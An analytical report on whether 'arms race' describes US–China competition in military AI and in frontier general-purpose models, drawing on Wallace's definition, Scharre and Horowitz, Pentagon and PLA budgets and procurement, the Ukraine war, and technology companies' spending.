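# Does "arms race" describe military AI better than it describes frontier general-purpose models?

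## What would make competition in AI an arms race?

In international relations, an arms race is a contest in which rival states build up their armed forces quickly and in response to one another. The term is now commonly used for competition in artificial intelligence, especially between the United States and China. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) traces how people with opposite aims came to use it. In 2015, AI and robotics researchers used it in an open letter warning against autonomous weapons. By 2020, Will Roper, the US Air Force's chief buyer of equipment, was writing that the United States might lose a "digital arms race with China." The phrase now covers two rather different competitions, one over military use of AI and one, mostly among companies, over the most capable general-purpose models.

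Calling AI competition an arms race affects policy. If AI is a kind of weapon that two states are stockpiling, the natural remedy is arms control, with agreed ceilings and inspectors to check them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defence think tank, calls that a category error, arguing that AI is a general capability and that states compete over its inputs, such as chips, chip factories and talent. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), observes that people who declare an arms race usually want bigger budgets or a way to attack the government. He also thinks that trying to win by hindering the opponent can damage America's own capacity to innovate. Colin Kahl objects in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that Washington treats AI as a contest with a single finish line. Scharre worries that talk of an arms race may encourage militaries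 to field AI before they have tested it.

In this report, military AI means AI that armed forces buy or build, for tasks ranging from steering drones and choosing targets to sorting intelligence and managing supplies. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. A general-purpose technology has uses across the whole economy, as electricity does. Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.

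Military AI and frontier models overlap. In a paper on international security, OpenAI distinguishes systems capable of broad mental work from narrow applications such as image recognition, but says the boundary is blurring. For example, Scharre (2026) writes in *Losing the War of the Future*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, that the US military has used AI to prioritise targets in Iran and runs large language models inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that pools intelligence for analysts.

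### Wallace's definition

Scharre takes the definition of "arms race" from Michael Wallace's 1979 article *Arms Races and Escalation*. In an arms race, as Wallace defines it, military spending grows at abnormal rates in two or more states at the same time, and the growth comes from the pressure of their military rivalry rather than from unrelated domestic forces. The states' foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities are roughly comparable, so a great power that arms against a tiny neighbour is not in an arms race with it.

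Wallace put numbers on the first condition. Military budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 to 25. A budget growing at 4.5 percent doubles in about sixteen years, at 10 percent in a little over seven, and at 25 percent in about three.

Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions of comparable strength and interdependent policy. Whether their competition in AI is an arms race then depends on two tests. The spending test is whether military spending is growing abnormally fast on both sides. The rivalry test is whether the rival's military causes that growth, rather than domestic forces such as profit.

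The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a classic case. Britain built warships to keep its lead and Germany built them to narrow it, so each side's programme gave the other a reason to build more. AI systems are much harder to count than warships. Lewis points out that in earlier arms races anyone could count battleships or missiles to see who was ahead, even if the count did not show who would use them well.

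This definition depends on the rate of growth, so a state can modernise its forces with a particular enemy in mind without being in an arms race. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, though Scharre finds that a rapid rise in spending or forces above normal levels is a common criterion. A build-up of 8 percent a year on both sides would not count as an arms race under Wallace's definition but might under a looser one.

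### Scharre's case against the label

Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, is now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the 2021 article, Scharre likens AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank, and expects the larger long-run gains to come from civilian uses, through productivity and economic growth.

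This first step is weaker than it seems. Wallace's definition concerns military spending, whatever it is spent on, and Scharre accepts that militaries can put AI into weapons. Two states could therefore run an arms race in AI-guided drones even though AI in general is not a weapon. The naval race was likewise an arms race even though the steam engines that powered battleships also had civilian uses.

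Scharre judged US military spending on AI far too low for an arms race. Bloomberg Government, a research service, estimated that the Department of Defense spent $5 billion on AI-related research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private investment was far larger, but most of it was not going into weapons, so counting it would weaken the case for calling the competition an arms race.

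Wallace's threshold is a rate of growth, so AI's share of the budget does not test it directly. At 0.7 percent of the total, AI spending could double in a year and add only 0.7 of a percentage point to the growth of the whole budget, leaving an ordinary rise of 4 or 5 percent well below 10. If only the AI part of the budget counts, the 2020 figure is very weak evidence either way, because small sums can grow extremely fast. Scharre offers no matching figure for China, but we would not need one to rule out an arms race, because the definition requires rapid growth on both sides.

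Scharre's preferred description is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to become safer make other states less safe. The idea is broader than an arms race and has no spending threshold. Such steps are not obviously bad for the state that takes them first, since making a rival less secure may deter it, a point Scharre takes from the political scientist Charles Glaser. But if the rival responds in kind, both may end up with the same balance as before and less money, or with a worse kind of war. Germany turned to chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and both sides suffered more without either gaining a great military advantage.

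### Speed and shortcuts

Scharre worries that AI could make war worse by making it too fast for people to control. Because machines react faster than humans, a military may feel obliged to automate more of its decisions if its rival does, even if the machines decide less well, since speed can matter more than the quality of a decision. Both sides would then have less control over how a war escalates and more difficulty stopping it, possibly without either gaining an advantage. Stock markets offer a partial precedent, since automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes" in which prices lurch within moments. Regulators can halt trading, but no comparable authority over states can halt a war.

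Scharre does call this an "arms race in speed", which can confuse readers who know the article's title. Scharre uses the term as biologists do, for predator and prey evolving against each other with no lasting gain to either, and says that this race does not meet the definition used in security studies. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre said that large-scale warfare too fast for humans to keep up with was perhaps thirty or forty years away, except in cyberspace.

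The other danger is haste in fielding new systems. Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, a tilting-rotor aircraft whose four crashes during development killed 30 US service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift. This caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The case is good evidence that a hurried military will skip tests, but weaker evidence that foreign rivalry causes the hurry, because the pressure the programme's manager described was a funding deadline. Scharre relies on reasoning about incentives for the link to rivalry, and suggested in the later interview that the PLA might take more risks because it feels behind.

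### Has Scharre changed his mind?

Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) presents competition in AI as a struggle over data, computing hardware, talent and the institutions that turn these into something useful. When a Carnegie Council interviewer remarked that the book avoids the term "arms race" while still describing a race to lead in AI, Scharre answered that "we are not in an arms race" and put AI at about 1 percent of the US military budget.

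Scharre is blunter in the 80,000 Hours interview, which his think tank, CNAS, posted in December 2025. He says the competition is "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense, and that AI, at 1 percent of the budget, is "not even a priority" next to the F-35 fighter. He described the Bloomberg work behind that percentage as a couple of years old, so the interview is poor evidence about 2025 budgets, though it is good evidence that his opinion is settled. The term he was resisting was still in use that month, when the trade outlet Defense One released a podcast episode titled *Paul Scharre explains the global AI arms race* (2025).

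Scharre now describes an "adoption competition" instead of an arms race, meaning a competition to put the technology to effective use. Scharre argues that the US military is five to ten years behind the frontier of AI, so American laboratories' lead of six to twelve months over Chinese ones hardly affects it. The 2026 essay repeats the point and refers to the "supposed 'AI race'" between two countries at near parity. Its tone is more urgent than that of the 2021 work. Scharre wants a wartime pace of experiment, more cheap drones and tighter controls on chip sales to China. These proposals are somewhat at odds with the earlier warning about haste, though Scharre also calls for guardrails, training and shared testing with industry.

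### Horowitz on who gains

Michael Horowitz compared AI with engines and electricity three years before Scharre, who cites him. Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon under President Biden. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he called AI an enabler because it can steer a vehicle, interpret a video feed or help to coordinate a battle. He was more interested in who would gain from the competition than in what to call it.

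Horowitz's "adoption capacity" theory holds that how fast a military innovation spreads, and whom it benefits, depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. The money required depends partly on whether commercial firms already make the underlying technology. Reorganisation is harder when the innovation challenges a military's view of its main task or threatens the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. The British invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but the Royal Navy was devoted to battleships and saw carriers mainly as a source of spotter planes for them. Japan and the United States used carriers as floating airfields, which changed naval war. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies.

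Horowitz's 2018 article argues that the advantage of being first in AI depends on the technology, although Horowitz is often associated with the view that being first brings little lasting advantage. If military uses grow out of commercial AI, they will spread quickly and a close follower can catch up. If the most valuable uses have no civilian counterpart, such as software that manages an entire battle, or if the necessary compute is too expensive for most countries, copying will be slow and early adopters may keep a real lead. General-purpose models seem closer to the first case. Scharre's 2026 essay puts Chinese models only a few months behind American ones, partly because Chinese firms train theirs on the American models. That gap doesn't show how large a lead could be in battle-management software built in secret.

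Horowitz expected security dilemmas whether AI spread slowly or quickly. When it spreads slowly, states hurry for fear of a gap they could not close, and when it spreads quickly, they hurry to keep up. A rival's progress in AI is harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so each side will tend to assume the worst.

Horowitz has continued to focus on adoption. In a 2025 interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, he worried that American companies would make the breakthroughs but the US government would be slow to use them, and that China might make them later but benefit faster. The Council on Foreign Relations lists a February 2026 article by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn titled *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*.

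Scharre and Horowitz agree that AI is a general-purpose technology, that military competition over it is real and creates a security dilemma, and that the army that uses AI best will gain more than the country that invents it. They treat the term "arms race" differently. Scharre tests it against a definition, rejects it and advises governments not to use it. Horowitz noted in 2018 that people increasingly used the term, but did not say whether it was accurate. He thought a comparison with the space race was imprecise but might be useful if it prompted officials to act. They also emphasise different risks. Scharre's 2021 article is mostly about accidents and loss of control, whereas Horowitz's is about a leading power that fails to reorganise and falls behind.

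A finish line would make most sense for AGI, but Horowitz doubts that there is one. The 2018 article largely set AGI aside, allowing that it could matter if the first country to build it locked in military or economic leadership, which Horowitz thought unlikely. Asked in the ChinaTalk interview whether China might attack the United States to stop it from reaching AGI, Horowitz replied that such a strike presumes three things: that AGI arrives at one moment and brings a sudden jump in capability, that coming second is worthless, and that a rival could see the moment approaching. Horowitz gave reasons to doubt all three. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, the research centre in Pennsylvania where Horowitz works, takes the race more seriously but argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly.

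Scharre expects more from the technology, and sooner. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre called it "kind of bonkers" to dismiss the idea that AGI could transform society within a few decades, and said that developments once expected in 2040 were already happening. But Scharre is impatient with accounts in which a superintelligent machine can do whatever its owner wants, because factories and missiles still obey physical limits. Scharre worries most about engineered diseases and cyberattacks by people using widely available AI, and a country could face both even if it won a race to AGI.

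## Is US–China competition in military AI an arms race?

US–China competition in military AI probably does not yet meet Wallace's definition of an arms race, though the case is stronger than when Scharre examined it in 2021. The Pentagon has requested enormous increases for drones and AI, and the PLA is looking for AI tools that would be most useful against American ships and satellites. But Congress seems unlikely to approve most of the Pentagon's request, China's official military budget is growing more slowly than Wallace's 10 percent threshold, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that budget goes to AI.

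### A budget request 240 times larger

The most striking increase in the American request is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a small office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. It absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much.

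That multiple exaggerates the change, because the office dates only from 2025 and had a tiny budget. The Pentagon's total budget request for drones is a fairer comparison. For fiscal 2026 it requested $16.5 billion, of which $13.4 billion was for autonomous systems and the rest for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. For 2027 it requested about $75 billion, more than four times as much, though that figure also includes some munitions and an uncrewed combat aircraft.

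Much of this money is not for AI. All but $1 billion of DAWG's request belongs to a programme named Drone Dominance, which the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides into five parts. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

| Purpose | Request, $ billion | Share of programme |
|---|---|---|
| Buying drones for air, land and sea | 16.85 | 31% |
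| Defence against drones | 14.40 | 27% |
| Logistics | 13.53 | 25% |
| Software that lets drones work together | 4.50 | 8% |
| Personnel and training | 4.32 | 8% |

Only the software line is mainly for AI. Some of the drones will carry AI, but a person can fly a small drone by remote control without it. The logistics money would pay for leased sites and thousands of container platforms. DAWG's request is 3.8 percent of the department's $1.45 trillion total, and the software line is 0.3 percent of that total.

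The same document contains a better example of military AI spending. The department requested $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", meaning government-owned computing centres, some contractor-run capacity and portable computers for use near the front. It also requested $2.4 billion for a classified programme of "AI-enabled deterrence" and $500 million for projects in areas such as intelligence reporting and maintenance. With the drone software, these requests come to $53.4 billion, or 3.7 percent of the department's total request. Scharre's figure for 2020 was 0.7 percent, though it covered only research and development. If Congress approved all of this, American spending on military AI would be growing abnormally fast.

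### What Congress is likely to approve

The Pentagon placed nearly all this money in a separate reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said this approach gives the department more freedom over when to commit the money, which suits fast-changing technology. It also left the drone plan dependent on a bill that senior Republicans already doubted in June, Insinna (2026) reported in *'Not an option'*.

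By November the bill's prospects had worsened. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said that Congress was out of time for reconciliation and that he expected a final budget closer to $1 trillion than $1.5 trillion (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

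The Senate Appropriations Committee tried to save part of the plan through the ordinary annual budget. *Defense, 2027*, the committee's summary of its November bill, lists an additional $3 billion for DAWG. That is 0.28 percent of the bill's $1,072.7 billion, compared with 3.8 percent under the Pentagon's request. If the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the Pentagon's base request, which the wording leaves unclear, the share is 0.37 percent. Even $3 billion would be about thirteen times what DAWG received in 2026, but it would still be a small share of the whole budget.

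The Senate Appropriations Committee also objected to how the Pentagon wanted to pay, arguing in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that lasting progress depends on steady annual increases and not on "one-time infusions of cash alone". The Pentagon had committed only half the money from the previous reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. An arms race usually lasts for years, so a single surge in funding would be weak evidence of one even if the Pentagon got the money.

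Congress had not settled the full-year defence budget by December 3. Senate leaders were preparing a temporary measure to keep the government running after December 11, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). The talks covered new money for depleted munitions and a possible ban on funding offensive operations against Iran.

The Pentagon is nevertheless reorganising in preparation for the drones. An internal memo of November 30 sets October 1, 2027 as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A permanent command needs legislation. Purchases so far are more modest than the announcements. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a recent competition, according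 to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). When officials announced billions of dollars in counter-drone awards in September, they had committed $50 million, less than 1 percent of the money, according to *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (Lawrence, 2026).

Whether total US military spending is growing abnormally depends on whether we count one-time money. The full request was 42 percent larger than the current year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), which implies a current budget of about $1.06 trillion. A final budget of $1.1 trillion would be an increase of only 4 percent. But the current figure includes one-time money from the last reconciliation law. The regular defence spending act for 2026 provided roughly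 $840 billion, so the Senate bill would raise regular spending by more than a quarter.

### Chinese spending

China's official figures don't show abnormal growth. Beijing announced a 7 percent rise in its defence budget for 2026, after rises of 7.2 percent in each of the previous three years. Chinese inflation has been very low, so the real increase is similar. That is faster than Wallace's historical norm but too slow to count as an arms race.

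China's official budget leaves out some military costs, and the Pentagon's 2024 report on Chinese military power estimated that actual spending was 40 to 90 percent higher than announced. This gap affects the level of spending more than its growth rate. If the unpublished part grows as fast as the published part, total spending still grows by 7 percent a year. The unpublished part would have to grow much faster to push total growth above 10 percent.

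AI spending is harder still to estimate. China doesn't publish a defence budget detailed enough to separate AI from other equipment. Some contracts are secret, and an AI component may be a small part of a ship or missile whose price nobody has disclosed. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China also draws on civilian companies and universities for military work, so money from outside the defence budget can pay for technology the PLA later uses. Analysts also disagree about what counts as AI rather than ordinary software. PLA spending on AI could be doubling every year without showing up in the official total, and without a spending figure, Wallace's test can't establish whether the competition is an arms race.

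### What the PLA is trying to buy

The best public evidence comes from procurement notices. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have published three studies of them.

*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was a little under 1 percent of China's official defence budget at the time, close to the American share that Scharre thought far too low for an arms race. The estimate relies on published contracts and covers only one year, so we can't calculate a growth rate from it.

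*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, examines 2,857 notices of AI-related PLA awards from 2023 and 2024. The awards went to 1,560 organisations, an average of fewer than two each. State-owned defence groups remained important, but many younger companies without obvious ties to the state also won work. This pattern suggests that the PLA draws on a broad commercial industry. It doesn't show how much the PLA paid or whether the products worked.

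The newest study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, in which PLA units invited companies to bid. The researchers found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

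Most of the requests have small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. None is for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think many are experiments or prototypes, for which the PLA may expect a high failure rate. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of material in at least ten languages for making deepfakes, which are synthetic images, video or audio of real people.

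The absence of major weapons from these requests is weak evidence that China isn't building them. The PLA published the requests largely to attract companies that had not worked with it before, and it would presumably keep its most important programmes off a public website. The study also leaves most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later work, so we cannot compare it directly with American spending on drones. Its definition of "AI-related" is broad enough to include virtual reality and data storage. Other scholars will find the work hard to check because the requests are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual documents.

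The counts of 343, 2,857 and 9,000 are not directly comparable. The first study counted contracts, the second award notices and the third invitations to bid, and the studies covered different periods and used different collection methods. Together, the counts are good evidence that the PLA wants AI for a very wide range of tasks, but poor evidence of how fast its spending is rising.

### Is the rivalry causing the growth?

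The procurement studies are more useful for the rivalry test. A military might buy AI for payroll or truck maintenance whoever its enemies are. Tools for finding very quiet submarines or jamming satellites make much more sense against an opponent that depends on such submarines and satellites, and China's obvious opponent of that kind is the United States. Probasco and colleagues found many PLA requests for technology to detect American ships and submarines, including sonar analysis to help identify submarines and guide torpedoes. The PLA also sought tools to track satellites and interfere with their signals. In a war over Taiwan, American submarines could threaten an invasion fleet, and satellites would help American forces find it.

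The inference has limits. Sensors that map the seabed or follow fish can also help to find submarines, and the researchers assumed a military purpose because a military had made the request. The Chinese word for "target" can simply mean an object that software should detect. More importantly, these requests show that rivalry affects what the PLA buys, whereas Wallace's test concerns why spending grows. The PLA is also responding mainly to American submarines and satellites rather than to American AI, and China would want to find those submarines even if the US Navy used no AI.

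Some of the PLA's demand for AI has domestic causes. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees AI that supports commanders' decisions as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Other requests concern guarding bases, scanning phones for signs of gambling and spreading propaganda in Tibet.

American motives are mixed too. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, said in 2023 that Replicator would counter the PLA's advantage in numbers, but the programme cost only about $500 million a year. When officials presented the far larger drone request in 2026, they pointed to Ukraine. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped to present the budget, told DefenseScoop that the military needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and on a large scale. The Senate Appropriations Committee named China first among the adversaries that justified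 its bill, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea. Rogers wanted any reconciliation bill to concentrate on the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. Rivalry with China is one cause of the growth in American spending, but recent wars explain a good deal of it.

### Chinese doctrine and diplomacy

Chinese leaders have made AI a goal of military modernisation. They describe three stages: mechanisation, which added vehicles and other machinery; "informatization", which added networks and data; and "intelligentization", which adds AI and related technologies. PLA doctrine is that an army can paralyse its enemy by striking communications, sensors and command posts, and the PLA wants AI to help find those weak points quickly. This is a plan for fighting a technologically advanced military, which supports the view that the PLA has the United States in mind, but it does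 not commit China to a particular level of spending.

Chinese defence experts are less confident than the doctrine suggests. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 59 Chinese-language journal articles by military officers and other defence specialists. Many worried that the PLA lacked good data, reliable networks and adequate testing, or that commanders could not trust AI systems in battle. Some thought China was behind the United States. Such doubts could slow the use of AI, but they could also be used to argue for spending more to catch up, as Horowitz's account of the security dilemma would predict.

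China publicly opposes arms races. A 2021 Chinese position paper on military AI urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology. China also says it opposes an arms race in space, but it has shown that it can destroy a satellite in orbit, and Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for help with targeting in space. Such statements are weak evidence of what a military is doing, as are American officials' claims that their own build-up is defensive.

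After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). That agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A broader promise could help with Scharre's worry about wars that move too fast for people, if both armies kept it. But it doesn't limit spending, and neither country has described a way to check the other's software.

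### The war in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine is an example of rapid military competition over AI. Both sides use huge numbers of small attack drones, which pilots steer by radio. Each side learned to jam the other's signals, so engineers changed frequencies, connected drones to their pilots with long fibre-optic cables, and added AI that keeps a drone on course to its target after the radio link fails. Both armies then tried to stop the improved drones with nets, guns and other drones. Whitney told reporters that the technology now changes in weeks, whereas American defence production normally takes years.

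Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. An army might then need one or two drones for a target that had previously taken eight or nine. These figures may reflect favourable conditions, and an enemy will look for ways to bring them down. AI-guided drones were also a small share of Ukraine's total. In 2025 the company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits, enough for fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 4.5 million small attack drones the government planned to buy that year.

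This is limited evidence about the United States and China. Russia and Ukraine are already at war, so each learns within days whether a countermeasure works and has an urgent reason to fund the next one. The United States and China have to rely on tests, exercises, espionage and wars fought by others. The geography also differs. Most small attack drones in Ukraine fly no more than a few tens of kilometres, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest and American forces would have to operate across much of the Pacific.

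The war in Ukraine may weaken the case that the United States and China are in an arms race. American officials cite the war to justify buying drones, and the PLA has requested AI to translate Ukrainian texts, documents and images, which suggests that China is studying the war too. If both countries spend more because they have watched the same war, their budgets could rise together without either rise causing the other. But the causes are hard to separate, because each country is surely also asking how the other would use what it has learned.

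## Is the competition to build frontier models an arms race?

Companies fund almost all frontier models, so the competition to build them isn't an arms race in Wallace's sense, even though their spending is growing far faster than Wallace's threshold. US officials have called it a race anyway, despite little evidence that China is trying to reach AGI first. Fear of China makes some American companies less willing to slow down, but it probably explains little of their spending.

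### Spending and the gap between models

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the 2026 total is nearly three times the level of two years earlier. This implies growth of about 70 percent a year, well above Wallace's threshold of 10 percent.

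The four companies' spending is about two-thirds of the Senate's defence bill for 2027, and about fourteen times the $53.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI. Some of the companies' spending has little to do with AI, since Amazon's total also covers warehouses.

Chinese companies spend much less. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years for cloud computing and AI, which it said was more than it had spent on them in the previous decade. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about 160 billion yuan, or $23 billion, in 2026. That is roughly a tenth of what Amazon expects to spend this year. These plans are old for a fast-moving industry, so they are better evidence of the difference in scale than of how fast Chinese spending is growing.

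The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research group Forethought. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart.

The gap between their best models is much smaller. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Parrack also puts the American lead at a few months. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how Chinese laboratories have become very good at getting more from limited computing power. They have also trained models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called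 distillation. Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of their success, but to the extent that their success depends on it, Chinese companies might fall further behind if they lost access to American models.

### Profit, competition and fear of China

This spending fails Wallace's spending test because it isn't military. The companies build data centres to run their own products and to rent computing power to customers, and armed forces are only one kind of customer. Before the First World War, British shipyards built merchant ships and battleships, but historians don't count the merchant ships as part of the naval race.

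The companies say they expect to make money. Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's finance chief, told investors in 2025 that AI had "the potential for strong returns on invested capital over the long term", CFO Dive reported. We should expect a finance chief to say that whatever the company's motives. But customers are buying. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both announced strong growth in their cloud businesses in October 2026. Shareholders are also watching for returns and could force the companies to cut back if none appear, whereas a navy doesn't have to recoup what it spends on battleships.

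Competition between companies is a second reason, and it is hard to separate from the pursuit of profit. If American companies are a few months apart and Chinese ones are 6–12 months behind, an American company that slows down will usually lose customers to another American company first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei blames "commercial incentives" for a possible race to the bottom on safety.

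Some Chinese researchers feel the same pressure. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu Shengyu, who works at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, wrote in September that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". Liu said he kept working on AI that might soon replace him because other companies would build it anyway. He also wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, but he was worried about a company's power over society rather than an American attack.

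American companies would probably spend about as much on AI as they do now if every Chinese laboratory closed tomorrow, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google would still be competing for the same customers. Chinese models take some business from American ones. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model. But this is ordinary commercial competition, and an American company would have the same reason to respond if Qwen came from Canada. Fear of China matters more in Washington, where companies cite it when asking for favourable policies and officials cite it to justify them.

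### The official case for a race

In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Its evidence included China's 2017 national plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan is good evidence that Beijing wanted to lead in AI, but it covered areas from factories to health care and was not a plan to build AGI first. The commission also warned that the competition was unlike the race to the Moon. It wanted annual federal spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion by 2026, which is less than 5 percent of what the four companies expect to spend this year.

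The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that advises Congress, went much further in November 2024. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI and data centre companies, and priority for the industry under defence procurement rules. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission documented China's investment in AI and its military ambitions, but offered very little evidence that Beijing had a comparable programme for AGI. The analogy is also awkward because the United States began the Manhattan Project partly out of fear of a German bomb, but Germany scaled back its effort in 1942 and never came close to building one.

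The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. The plan argued that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country wins that race by having the most users, developers and infrastructure, so the plan's argument doesn't depend on AGI, and the plan gave no real evidence that China was racing to build it. The plan also said that slow adoption, especially by large organisations, was limiting the benefits of AI. Slow adoption is a better reason to help hospitals and factories use existing models than to hurry the next one.

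### Is China racing for AGI?

AGI has become more important to Beijing but is not, and may never be, the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, according to *Superpowers and AGI*, which Scharre's think tank, CNAS, published in August 2026. CNAS considered four interpretations of Chinese policy and concluded that the truth was a messy mixture of all four. It still advised Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China built it first.

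Some Chinese executives talk about AGI, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. But according to Brookings, most Chinese companies put more emphasis on efficiency, on spreading their models through free downloads, and on building AI into phones, cars and robots. Government policy also favors practical uses. The "AI Plus" initiative promotes AI in research, manufacturing, education and health care, and the latest five-year plan makes robots and other physical uses of AI a target industry. Schmidt, whose commission warned about China in 2021, and Selina Xu now argue that AGI is distracting American companies while China concentrates on practical uses.

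China's priorities may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of interest. Brookings attributes the Chinese approach partly to American export controls and smaller budgets, which make it almost impossible to match American compute. Those priorities could change quickly if chips became plentiful, so they are only moderate evidence of what China would do then. A secret AGI programme is also possible, though it would need huge numbers of scarce chips that Chinese companies want for their own products.

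### Does it matter who builds the best model first?

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that wide adoption of a general-purpose technology shifts power between countries more than inventing it does. One of Ding's cases is the second industrial revolution, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when Germany dominated synthetic dyes and led in much of chemistry but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding gives much of the credit to machine tools, which could cut metal parts precisely enough to be interchangeable. American makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars used them. The United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, and its industries agreed on standards, such as those for screw threads, so these methods spread more widely there than in Britain or Germany.

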